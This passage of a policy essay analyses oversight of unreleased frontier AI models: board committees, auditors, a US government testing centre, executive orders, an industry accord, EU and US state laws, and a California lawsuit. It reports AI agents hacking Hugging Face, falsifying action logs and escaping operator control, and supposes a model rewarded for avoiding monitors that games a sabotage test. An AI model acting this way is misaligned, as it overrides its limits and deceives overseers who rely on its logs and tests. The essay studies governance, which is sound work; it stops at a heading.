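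Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what people can post. They report that the board has issued more than 200 decisions, with binding orders to leave posts up or take them down, and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is useful evidence that a company can tolerate an outside body it doesn't fully control. But Meta loses very little by restoring a post, whereas a developer that halts a large training run could lose its lead over its competitors.

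### Why directors may still fail to act

Directors may not understand the reports they receive. The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee have run large organisations, and Narasimhan's company has to prove that its drugs are safe, but neither member has a background in training AI models. They would probably have to ask an expert whether the underperformance in the example was serious, and the most convenient experts work for the head of research. OpenAI's committee is in a better position because its chair knows machine learning. Other boards could hire advisers who don't answer to management.

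They also can't act on something that nobody in the company has noticed. Even a perfect reporting line to OpenAI's committee could not have warned it in the week before the company noticed the Hugging Face attack. This is a good reason to give auditors direct access to logs and training data. If they have to rely on management's summaries, they may simply pass those summaries to the board under their own names.

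Any board that meets every few months will struggle to keep pace with AI development. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss several. They discuss quarterly, rapid and continuous audits as alternatives, but frequent audits take up researchers' time. A company could also agree in advance that certain findings automatically pause a run until directors have met, so that a manager who wants the run to finish can't simply wait for it to do so.

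Directors' interests may be the hardest problem. Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested, but not the directors they elect. Even a director with no shares may not want to be responsible for letting a competitor win. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A director who halted the training run that was making this possible would also stop the plan that investors had just funded.

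The law gives directors of a public benefit corporation some protection, because they can weigh other interests against profit. Twitter's directors had less freedom when Elon Musk offered to buy the company, according to Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story. He argues that Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic has also warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so shareholders could hardly claim that a pause was unforeseeable. But directors who are allowed to weigh safety against profit aren't obliged to choose safety. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly.

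Separating auditors from management can also cut them off from the researchers who know what is going wrong. Engineers may stop mentioning half-formed worries if anything they tell an auditor might reach the board. An auditor who never works with a training team may miss problems that are obvious to its members. The audit team could sit near the researchers, bring some of them in for temporary assignments, and settle minor problems with their managers. Auditors would still need to be able to report serious problems to the board without a manager's approval, and the board would still need to decide whether the chief audit executive keeps her job.

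## The US government's testing centre and whom it answers to

AI companies do not pay government evaluators and cannot dismiss them, which gives these evaluators an advantage over a company's auditors and most outside assessors. But their superiors in government may have their own reasons to dislike a finding. In the United States, the main civilian office that tests advanced AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department.

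### An office without legal powers

The centre has had three names in three years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, set it up as the AI Safety Institute after a 2023 directive from President Biden. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Donald Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office, ending a requirement that companies share safety data on advanced systems with the government.

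The office survived, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main job stayed more or less the same. It became CAISSI after Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

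According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's staff negotiate voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They also examine foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, though its own findings could give those governments reasons to regulate.

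The centre can examine unreleased models if their developers agree. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the centre test their models before and after deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The centre can't demand a model from a developer or delay a launch.

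The centre is also poorly funded. It gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer put AISI's budget at almost six times the centre's. In July, Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its models Mythos and Fable credited several discovered vulnerabilities to AISI and none to the American centre, though the centre may have found vulnerabilities that the companies didn't publish.

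### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June created a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order rules this out by specifying that its review section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

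The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the following process:

1. Officials develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for what counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models qualify.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies.
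3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

So the 30 days end at the first release to selected partners, which may come well before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

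The order can apply to a model that is still in training, because "under development" is broad enough to include a checkpoint from an unfinished run. A developer could ask the NSA to assess one. But the access period is counted back from a planned release, and a company that intends to keep a model for its own researchers has no release date. The order doesn't mention internal use. The company could still offer the model, but it would be doing so without any request in the order.

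The order also covers only a narrow set of dangers. A model could be very good at speeding up AI research or hiding its intentions and still fall outside the review because its hacking skills were ordinary. For models that qualify, the order provides for access to the model but doesn't mention training records or staff, so reviewers could learn what the model can do without finding out how training shaped its behaviour.

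OpenAI supported the order but wanted the civilian centre to run the evaluations. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, praised the centre's "sophisticated testing" and worried that companies wouldn't know how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA (Farrell, 2026, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*). "When do you hit the capability threshold?" he asked. Keeping the tests classified probably makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA set a sensible threshold.

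The order doesn't name the centre. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through NIST's director, which BGR notes was missing from the draft. Some officials thought the order set up a new group to do what the centre was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6 Sol

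The law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the framework "voluntary in form" but noted the extensive machinery it created. Within weeks, OpenAI went through a voluntary review that proved burdensome.

On the evening of the signing, Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right". About three weeks later, OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* (2026) describes a memo, first reported by The Information, in which Altman told staff that the administration would approve access customer by customer during the preview. OpenAI could launch with only about 20 partners. The terms were stricter than the company had expected, though it had known it might have to stagger the release.

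OpenAI objected to this kind of process in its launch announcement on 26 June, saying it shouldn't "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems. The company said it still trusted the administration's intentions. The objection has some force, since a model that finds software flaws is useful to whoever has to fix them, and a list of 20 partners leaves out most of those people. But the agencies hadn't finished writing the rules, so the treatment of Sol may reflect a hurried first attempt more than the framework itself.

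Companies could refuse such terms, but they probably accepted them partly because the government had stronger tools available. At around the same time, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to block Mythos and Fable. One legal start-up sued the government, claiming that losing Fable had done it immediate and existential harm. A developer that had seen a competitor's products blocked would think hard before refusing a voluntary request.

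The centre's technical work seems to have had little to do with either decision. Transformer reports that the centre was only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6. In Anthropic's case, the centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and the centre's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the outcome depended mostly on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government could therefore restrict a model's release without giving its own testers much say in whether the restriction made sense.

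The reported restrictions also applied only to OpenAI's customers, not to its own use of the model. Vetting customers is a reasonable way to stop criminals from misusing a model, but it couldn't have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because Sol took part in it during OpenAI's own test.

### A line to the White House

On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

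AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, reports that the centre's officials "recently were asked to informally report to an office of the White House", which it doesn't name. Its sources are two former government officials who knew about the continuing conversations and wanted to stay anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions.

The two reports may refer to the same change, but one describes a planned move of three people and the other an informal arrangement for the centre's officials. They use different kinds of sources, and those in the first include a serving White House official, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the centre is moving closer to the White House. It is much less clear who now gives its staff instructions, or whether Commerce can still overrule them.

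The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the centre, and it did not confirm or deny the new reporting line. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned his science and technology advisers to report on risks, and that he would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force.

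A White House official justified the move to The Information by saying that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to White House decision-making on AI. AP reports that supporters think the change could give the centre "more prominence — and perhaps more funding".

This argument is stronger than it may sound. Suppose the centre's testers find, a week before a launch, that a new model can break into the control systems of water plants. Ordinarily, the finding would go to NIST's director and then to the Commerce secretary, who might or might not persuade the president's advisers to read it. The treatment of Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 suggests that the advisers might not read it. With a direct line, the testers could tell the people who will decide.

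Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's conclusions in deference to the technology industry, according to AP. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was to "put in nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy that best serves the public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a broader push to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He said these decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

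The White House has controlled who runs the centre and what the public hears from it, though no public report shows that it has changed any of the centre's technical findings. In April, the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Fall, resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been acting director since.

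In June, officials including Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the executive order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times. White House officials also had it take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The halt wasn't total. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. That assessment is weak evidence that the centre could publish an embarrassing result about an American company, since criticism of a Chinese competitor doesn't hurt the administration.

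I therefore doubt that keeping the centre formally under Commerce would do much to protect it. The White House could dismiss its director and silence it under the old arrangement. The new arrangement makes the problem worse because the centre's senior officials would answer to two people, one of whom is Cairncross, who helped to stop the reports. If he disagreed with a finding, he could keep it from the public and from other parts of the government.

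The White House isn't neutral, though its interests differ from those of a research manager who needs to finish a training run. Trump describes AI as a race with China that will have one winner. IBTimes UK, citing CNBC, also reports that OpenAI and the White House have discussed a possible government stake in the company for more than a year. If the government bought one, the centre would be testing the products of a company that the government partly owned.

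Political pressure could also make findings harsher. After Burns's removal, Anthropic would have some reason to suspect the motives behind a damaging assessment of its models, even if the testers had been careful. The centre's independence therefore matters for getting companies to accept unfavourable findings, as well as for getting the public to trust favourable ones.

Reporting directly to the White House would be much less worrying if the centre could also publish its unclassified findings or send them straight to Congress, which began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House would still get the findings as quickly as it wants.

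### The White House Accord

The centre has no stated role in the administration's main agreement with the AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, did not sign it.

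The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's short text, which commits each company to four layers of control.

| Layer | What each company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and stop them from hacking other systems | How good the controls must be |
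| Internal team | To empower a team that checks whether the controls work and that problems get fixed | Whether management can overrule or dismiss the team |
| External auditor or evaluator | To work with an independent outsider who assesses whether the controls work | Who chooses and pays the outsider, what the outsider can see, and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the auditors' reports and make sure problems get fixed | Whether the directors can stop a training run |

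The accord covers unreleased models, because the companies promise to monitor their models "during training and deployment". The outside auditor's job is to assess that monitoring. Whether the accord covers internal use is less certain, because the text doesn't define deployment. A company could argue that it hadn't deployed a model used only by its own staff, though this would be a strained reading of an agreement about keeping models under control.

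A bigger weakness is that the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended". If OpenAI had never intended its monitors of written reasoning to cover cybersecurity tests, an auditor could have found every monitor working as intended on the day OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. To catch this, the auditor would have to assess whether the company's intentions were adequate, which the accord doesn't clearly require.

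The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms of the meeting as being that the companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

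Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of review. It is useful that six competitors accepted in writing that an outsider should check their controls during training. Meta, Google and xAI had said much less publicly about embedded evaluators than Anthropic and OpenAI had. But the promise is so general that a lab could easily keep it in form only. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked AP what role is left for government testing if the largest companies hire their own evaluators.

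The accord has produced few visible results so far. AP found in November that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. OpenAI presents its four November assessments as part of meeting its commitments, but the accord doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether the assessments are enough.

The most relevant government work since then has come from the centre, though NIST links it to a White House plan from 2025 and not to the accord. On 16 October the centre, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the practices are aimed particularly at agents not yet deployed and at "other high-risk, non-public systems". On paper, the government's guidance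 therefore applies most directly to the models least likely to be covered by its June order.

The document introduces the term "SI control incident". As The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains, this means that one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the operator's limits or safeguards. An agent that a hacker has tricked into stealing data doesn't count, because someone did instruct it. The Hugging Face attack almost certainly would count.

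Under the practices, companies should limit what agents can reach, test their monitors, and work with independent external auditors. After an incident, they should preserve the model and its training environment to the extent an investigation needs them. But the Hugging Face case showed that preserving a model doesn't guarantee that outside investigators can query it.

The agencies also recommend that companies start or resume a training run only if their senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, which leaves the decision with the people who most want the run to finish. The agencies advise companies to share details of incidents and near misses with the centre and the NSA, and with the public where appropriate, but companies can decline unless the law already requires them to report. If the centre receives such a report about an unreleased model, the officials who handle it may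 now answer to the White House.

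## How laws treat a powerful model that is never released

Companies can decline federal testing, and nobody can enforce the White House Accord. Laws in Europe and three American states do impose duties on AI developers, but many of those duties start when a company releases a product. A developer's duties are less clear for a model it never releases.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 10²⁷ computing operations, which is above every threshold in these laws. Researchers in its San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Paris offices use the model to design experiments and write training code for its successor. The company never sells the model or lets a customer use it.

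Four sets of rules could apply: the EU's AI Act, together with a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; and Illinois' SB 315.

| Law | What triggers a duty | Does internal use count? | Who receives information | Does an independent party examine the model? | When duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Placing a model on the market or putting a system into service | Probably, but untested | European regulators, perhaps without a detailed report on the model | Yes, if the model is in scope and the company has signed the Code | August 2025 |
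| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Yes | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Not required | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Yes | An office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Not required | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as in California | Yes | The state's emergency management agency and, for incidents and audits, the attorney general | Not required, but an auditor checks the company's compliance | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

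### What the company owes in three American states

Of the three state laws, only California's is already in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that closely tracks the other two in its definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

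The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the company can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages.

All three states define deployment as making a model available to a third party. The company in the example never does this, so it never has to publish the report that must accompany a new model. That report would have summarised its risk assessments and disclosed how far outside evaluators were involved.

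The company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

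The public doesn't see these summaries. When California lawmakers amended the bill, they removed risk assessments of internal models from public disclosure and gave the state confidential summaries instead, according to a California Legislature analysis. Confidentiality is easier to defend for an unreleased model than for a product, since a competitor could learn a lot from knowing what the model can do. But officials receive only a summary written by the company, and they don't automatically get test results, checkpoints or logs to check it against.

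New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. A company would have to give its name, offices, main owners and contacts, but wouldn't have to list its models. Officials would therefore know whom to ask about internal systems, but might not know that the unreleased model existed.

The company must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 15 days in California. The New York and Illinois texts define the term narrowly. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

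The Hugging Face attack might not have qualified under these definitions. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Some agents falsified entries in their action logs during a test of hacking skill, not deception, which brings the attack closer to the fourth kind. But OpenAI could have argued that the falsified logs didn't materially raise the risk of catastrophe. So a state might not hear about one of the most serious known failures of an internal model unless the developer mentioned it in a quarterly summary.

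### Why the European answer is less certain

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. The rules for systems cover putting a system into service, which includes a company supplying a system for its own use. That seems to describe the researchers' tool fairly well. The rules for models refer only to placing a model on the market.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper connect the two through Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. When a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as if it were on the market. A model that does research inside a company needs tools, permissions and connections to other software, so Kwon and Casper think the recital would cover most internal models in operational use.

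The company could point out that the same recital exempts a developer's own model when it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The company could argue that this exclusion permanently covers a model it never markets.

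These arguments are weaker for a model this powerful. The recital adds that models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The company's future products also depend on the model's research. But a recital guides how a law is interpreted and is not binding, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that important boundaries remain untested.

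Because the company has researchers in Paris, European regulators can much more easily argue that it has put the system into service in the EU. Their case would be weaker if the company closed its Paris office and kept the model and its users in the United States.

If the model is covered, the Code requires more outside scrutiny than any of the state laws. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. Signatories must also assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model.

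It is harder to determine what regulators would learn about the model itself. The Code asks for a detailed report, including test results, when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal systems, regulators mainly get the company's high-level description of its safety processes. That seems to conflict with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the company should arguably owe the detailed report too.

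### Exclusions for research, development and defence

The EU's research exclusion covers systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The words "sole purpose" make it fairly narrow. It would cover a model deliberately trained to deceive if researchers used it only to study deception. Kwon and Casper argue that using a system to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify. On that reading, the company's model falls outside the exclusion, even though it does only research.

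A separate exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A company can't complete a product's safety paperwork before it has built the product, and heavy duties could discourage useful experiments. But the exclusion assumes that development has a recognisable end. Suppose three researchers try out a checkpoint in March, fifty use it every day in May, and by July the company can't run its experiments without it. The exclusion should have ended at some point during those months, but nobody had to make a formal decision to trigger that.

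The American state laws contain no similar exemption for a company's own research. New York does exempt accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research consortium.

The states exclude some sharing with outsiders from their definitions of deployment. In New York, giving a third party access to a model doesn't count as deployment if the access is primarily for developing or evaluating the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds "researching" to those purposes. This encourages outside scrutiny, because a company can let METR test an unreleased model without having to publish a report. The Illinois wording covers research on the model, so it probably wouldn't cover a drug company that used the model to look for new medicines.

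Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The EU justifies this on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of its member states. The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion just as "sole purpose" limits the one for research. A version of the model that only a defence ministry used would be exempt, but the version doing commercial research in Paris would not.

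New York and Illinois instead exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and their definitions of a developer cover only nongovernmental bodies. A federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would therefore have no obligations under these laws. A private company with a military contract would still have to register and to manage the risks of its own training and internal use, though it could leave out harm from the government's lawful use of the model. The states presumably exempted federal activity because they have little power to regulate federal agencies.

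Developers can also cite national security to limit what the public learns about a model that is fully covered. They may redact published documents to protect national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

### The gaps identified in January 2026

In a paper published before Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper identified three ways internal systems could escape oversight: unclear scope, assessments that don't keep up with changing systems, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them.

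Their main example of unclear scope in the state laws is the word "extensively". A developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risks when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company, but neither California nor New York defined the term. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Illinois has now copied the phrase without defining it.

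This gap matters less than it may seem, because the word governs only one part of the framework. The duties to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries apply without it. A company could postpone its formal review by calling the first few months a trial, but the law would still cover the model.

Timing is a more serious problem. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, although no single change looked important enough to report. State law lets the company decide when it has substantially modified a model. A company can also introduce and retire an entire model between reports. Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026, so a quarterly summary could describe a model that the company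 had already replaced.

Illinois hasn't fixed this. Its text lets the developer specify another "reasonable schedule" for the summaries, and the agency's role is less clear than in New York, where the office must agree. The EU's Code handles the problem better by tying updates to events, such as giving a model more tools or more computation when it answers. But the company still judges whether a change has materially undermined its earlier case for safety.

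Officials' dependence on companies for information is hardest to remove, because an internal model has no customers to complain about it and no outside researchers to test it. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the US Department of Energy demand code, training data and model parameters, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment outside the developer's custody, which wouldn't affect a company that had no plans for such deployment.

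Registration in New York and Illinois identifies the developers, which solves part of this problem. Employees could help with the rest. California protects staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks when they report dangers, though lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, according to the California Legislature analysis. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own. An earlier text from the Illinois General Assembly bans retaliation against covered employees and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with the results going to directors every quarter.

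New York has another option that Kwon and Casper don't discuss. The office that administers the RAISE Act can adopt rules and consider extra reporting requirements where they would improve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask developers for a list of their internal models without a new law.

### What the Illinois auditor would check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Our company must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

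The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These terms resemble those that companies have negotiated with embedded evaluators, except that the developer can't decline the audit.

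The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days and send the same copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the law lets the company keep its redactions even then. So the state may know little more than the public about why an auditor reached a particular conclusion.

The bigger limitation is the audit's scope. The law calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which means the duties to write and follow a framework, publish the required reports, send the summaries and avoid misleading statements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, but does not have to test the model or look at how it behaved during training.

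Suppose the company promises in its framework to test any new model for sabotage before staff use it extensively. During reinforcement learning, the scoring accidentally rewards the model for avoiding its monitors. The model also learns to recognise tests, so it behaves well in the sabotage test and passes. An auditor who finds the test result, the responsible manager's signature and an accurate summary sent to the state can truthfully report that the company complied.

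An evaluator who examined the run itself would have a much better chance of finding the problem. OpenAI has promised METR checkpoints and records of the model's attempts from its largest RL run. An evaluator with that kind of access could look for episodes in which the model avoided its monitors and was rewarded for it.

Suppose the company skips the sabotage test because it is in a hurry. An evaluator studying the run might never ask whether the framework required the test, but an auditor should notice the missing result almost at once. Illinois will require roughly this check, which OpenAI's November assessments lack. The audit is useful, but it can't replace an examination of the run.

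The audit's value also depends on how demanding the framework is. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the standards to the company. A developer that makes precise promises gives its auditor more possible violations to find than one that only says it "may consider" a pause, so developers have an incentive to be vague. The law penalizes a developer for failing to follow its framework, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in the earlier Illinois General Assembly text, but has no comparable penalty for making weak promises.

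A federal rule could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The state can accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document, but only if the law or document requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The voluntary White House Accord probably wouldn't meet this condition.

Two California bills deal with auditors more directly. In versions from 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Such measures could help a developer or the public distinguish competent auditors from those chosen for convenience. Neither version would have required a company to give an auditor access to a training run.

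### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also act against a developer under older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He also claims that its conduct was a public nuisance, meaning that it affected a community or a considerable number of people.

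The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test such models in an environment it describes as flawed and exploitable. The suit also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

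Bonta has said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. According to International Business Times UK, the complaint bases that figure on OpenAI's statement to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

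Neither claim depends on how much computation OpenAI used or whether it released the models, so the state doesn't have to settle what counts as deployment. But it must prove its case after the damage has happened, and a company whose internal model has caused no visible trouble would be unlikely to face such a suit. The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted a very large number of violations. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how it operates. Such an order could directly change how OpenAI tests unreleased models, which is more than the New York and Illinois agencies can require when they read a developer's quarterly summary.

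## The arguments for and against exempting the most capable systems

California has asked a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models. Without such an order, developers still decide whether a training run continues.

| Case | Does it cover the most capable system? | Who chose the overseer? | What can a company or official withhold? | Who can publish? | Who can stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
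| METR's pilot at four developers | Yes, if each company handed over its strongest model | METR and each company, by agreement | Non-public details a company didn't clear for publication | METR | The company |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Yes, though the reported terms don't promise checkpoints | Anthropic | Customer data, legally privileged material and usually architecture | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic |
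| OpenAI's four assessors | Partly: the largest RL run and selected unreleased models | OpenAI | Anything outside the agreed scope | Mostly the assessors, subject to redaction | OpenAI |
| Company boards | Yes, in principle | A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors; the Foundation's board probably chooses OpenAI's committee | Whatever management doesn't pass on | Mainly the company | Anthropic's directors; OpenAI's committee may be able to halt only a release |
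| US federal testing | Only if the developer offers it | The government | Training records and staff, which the June order doesn't mention | The testing centre, though officials told it to stop in June | The developer, though the government has restricted releases |
| Laws in three US states | Yes, including internal use | In Illinois, the developer hires an auditor | The test results behind the summaries that officials receive | The developer, which in Illinois must publish a redacted audit | The developer, unless a court intervenes |

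The EU's AI Act probably covers internal use too, but that reading is untested.

No model in these cases is exempt because it is too capable. Most of the limits concern what an overseer can see or publish. No developer here openly argues for exempting its best model, so the argument for exemption has to draw on the reasons people give for narrower limits.

### Theft and leaks

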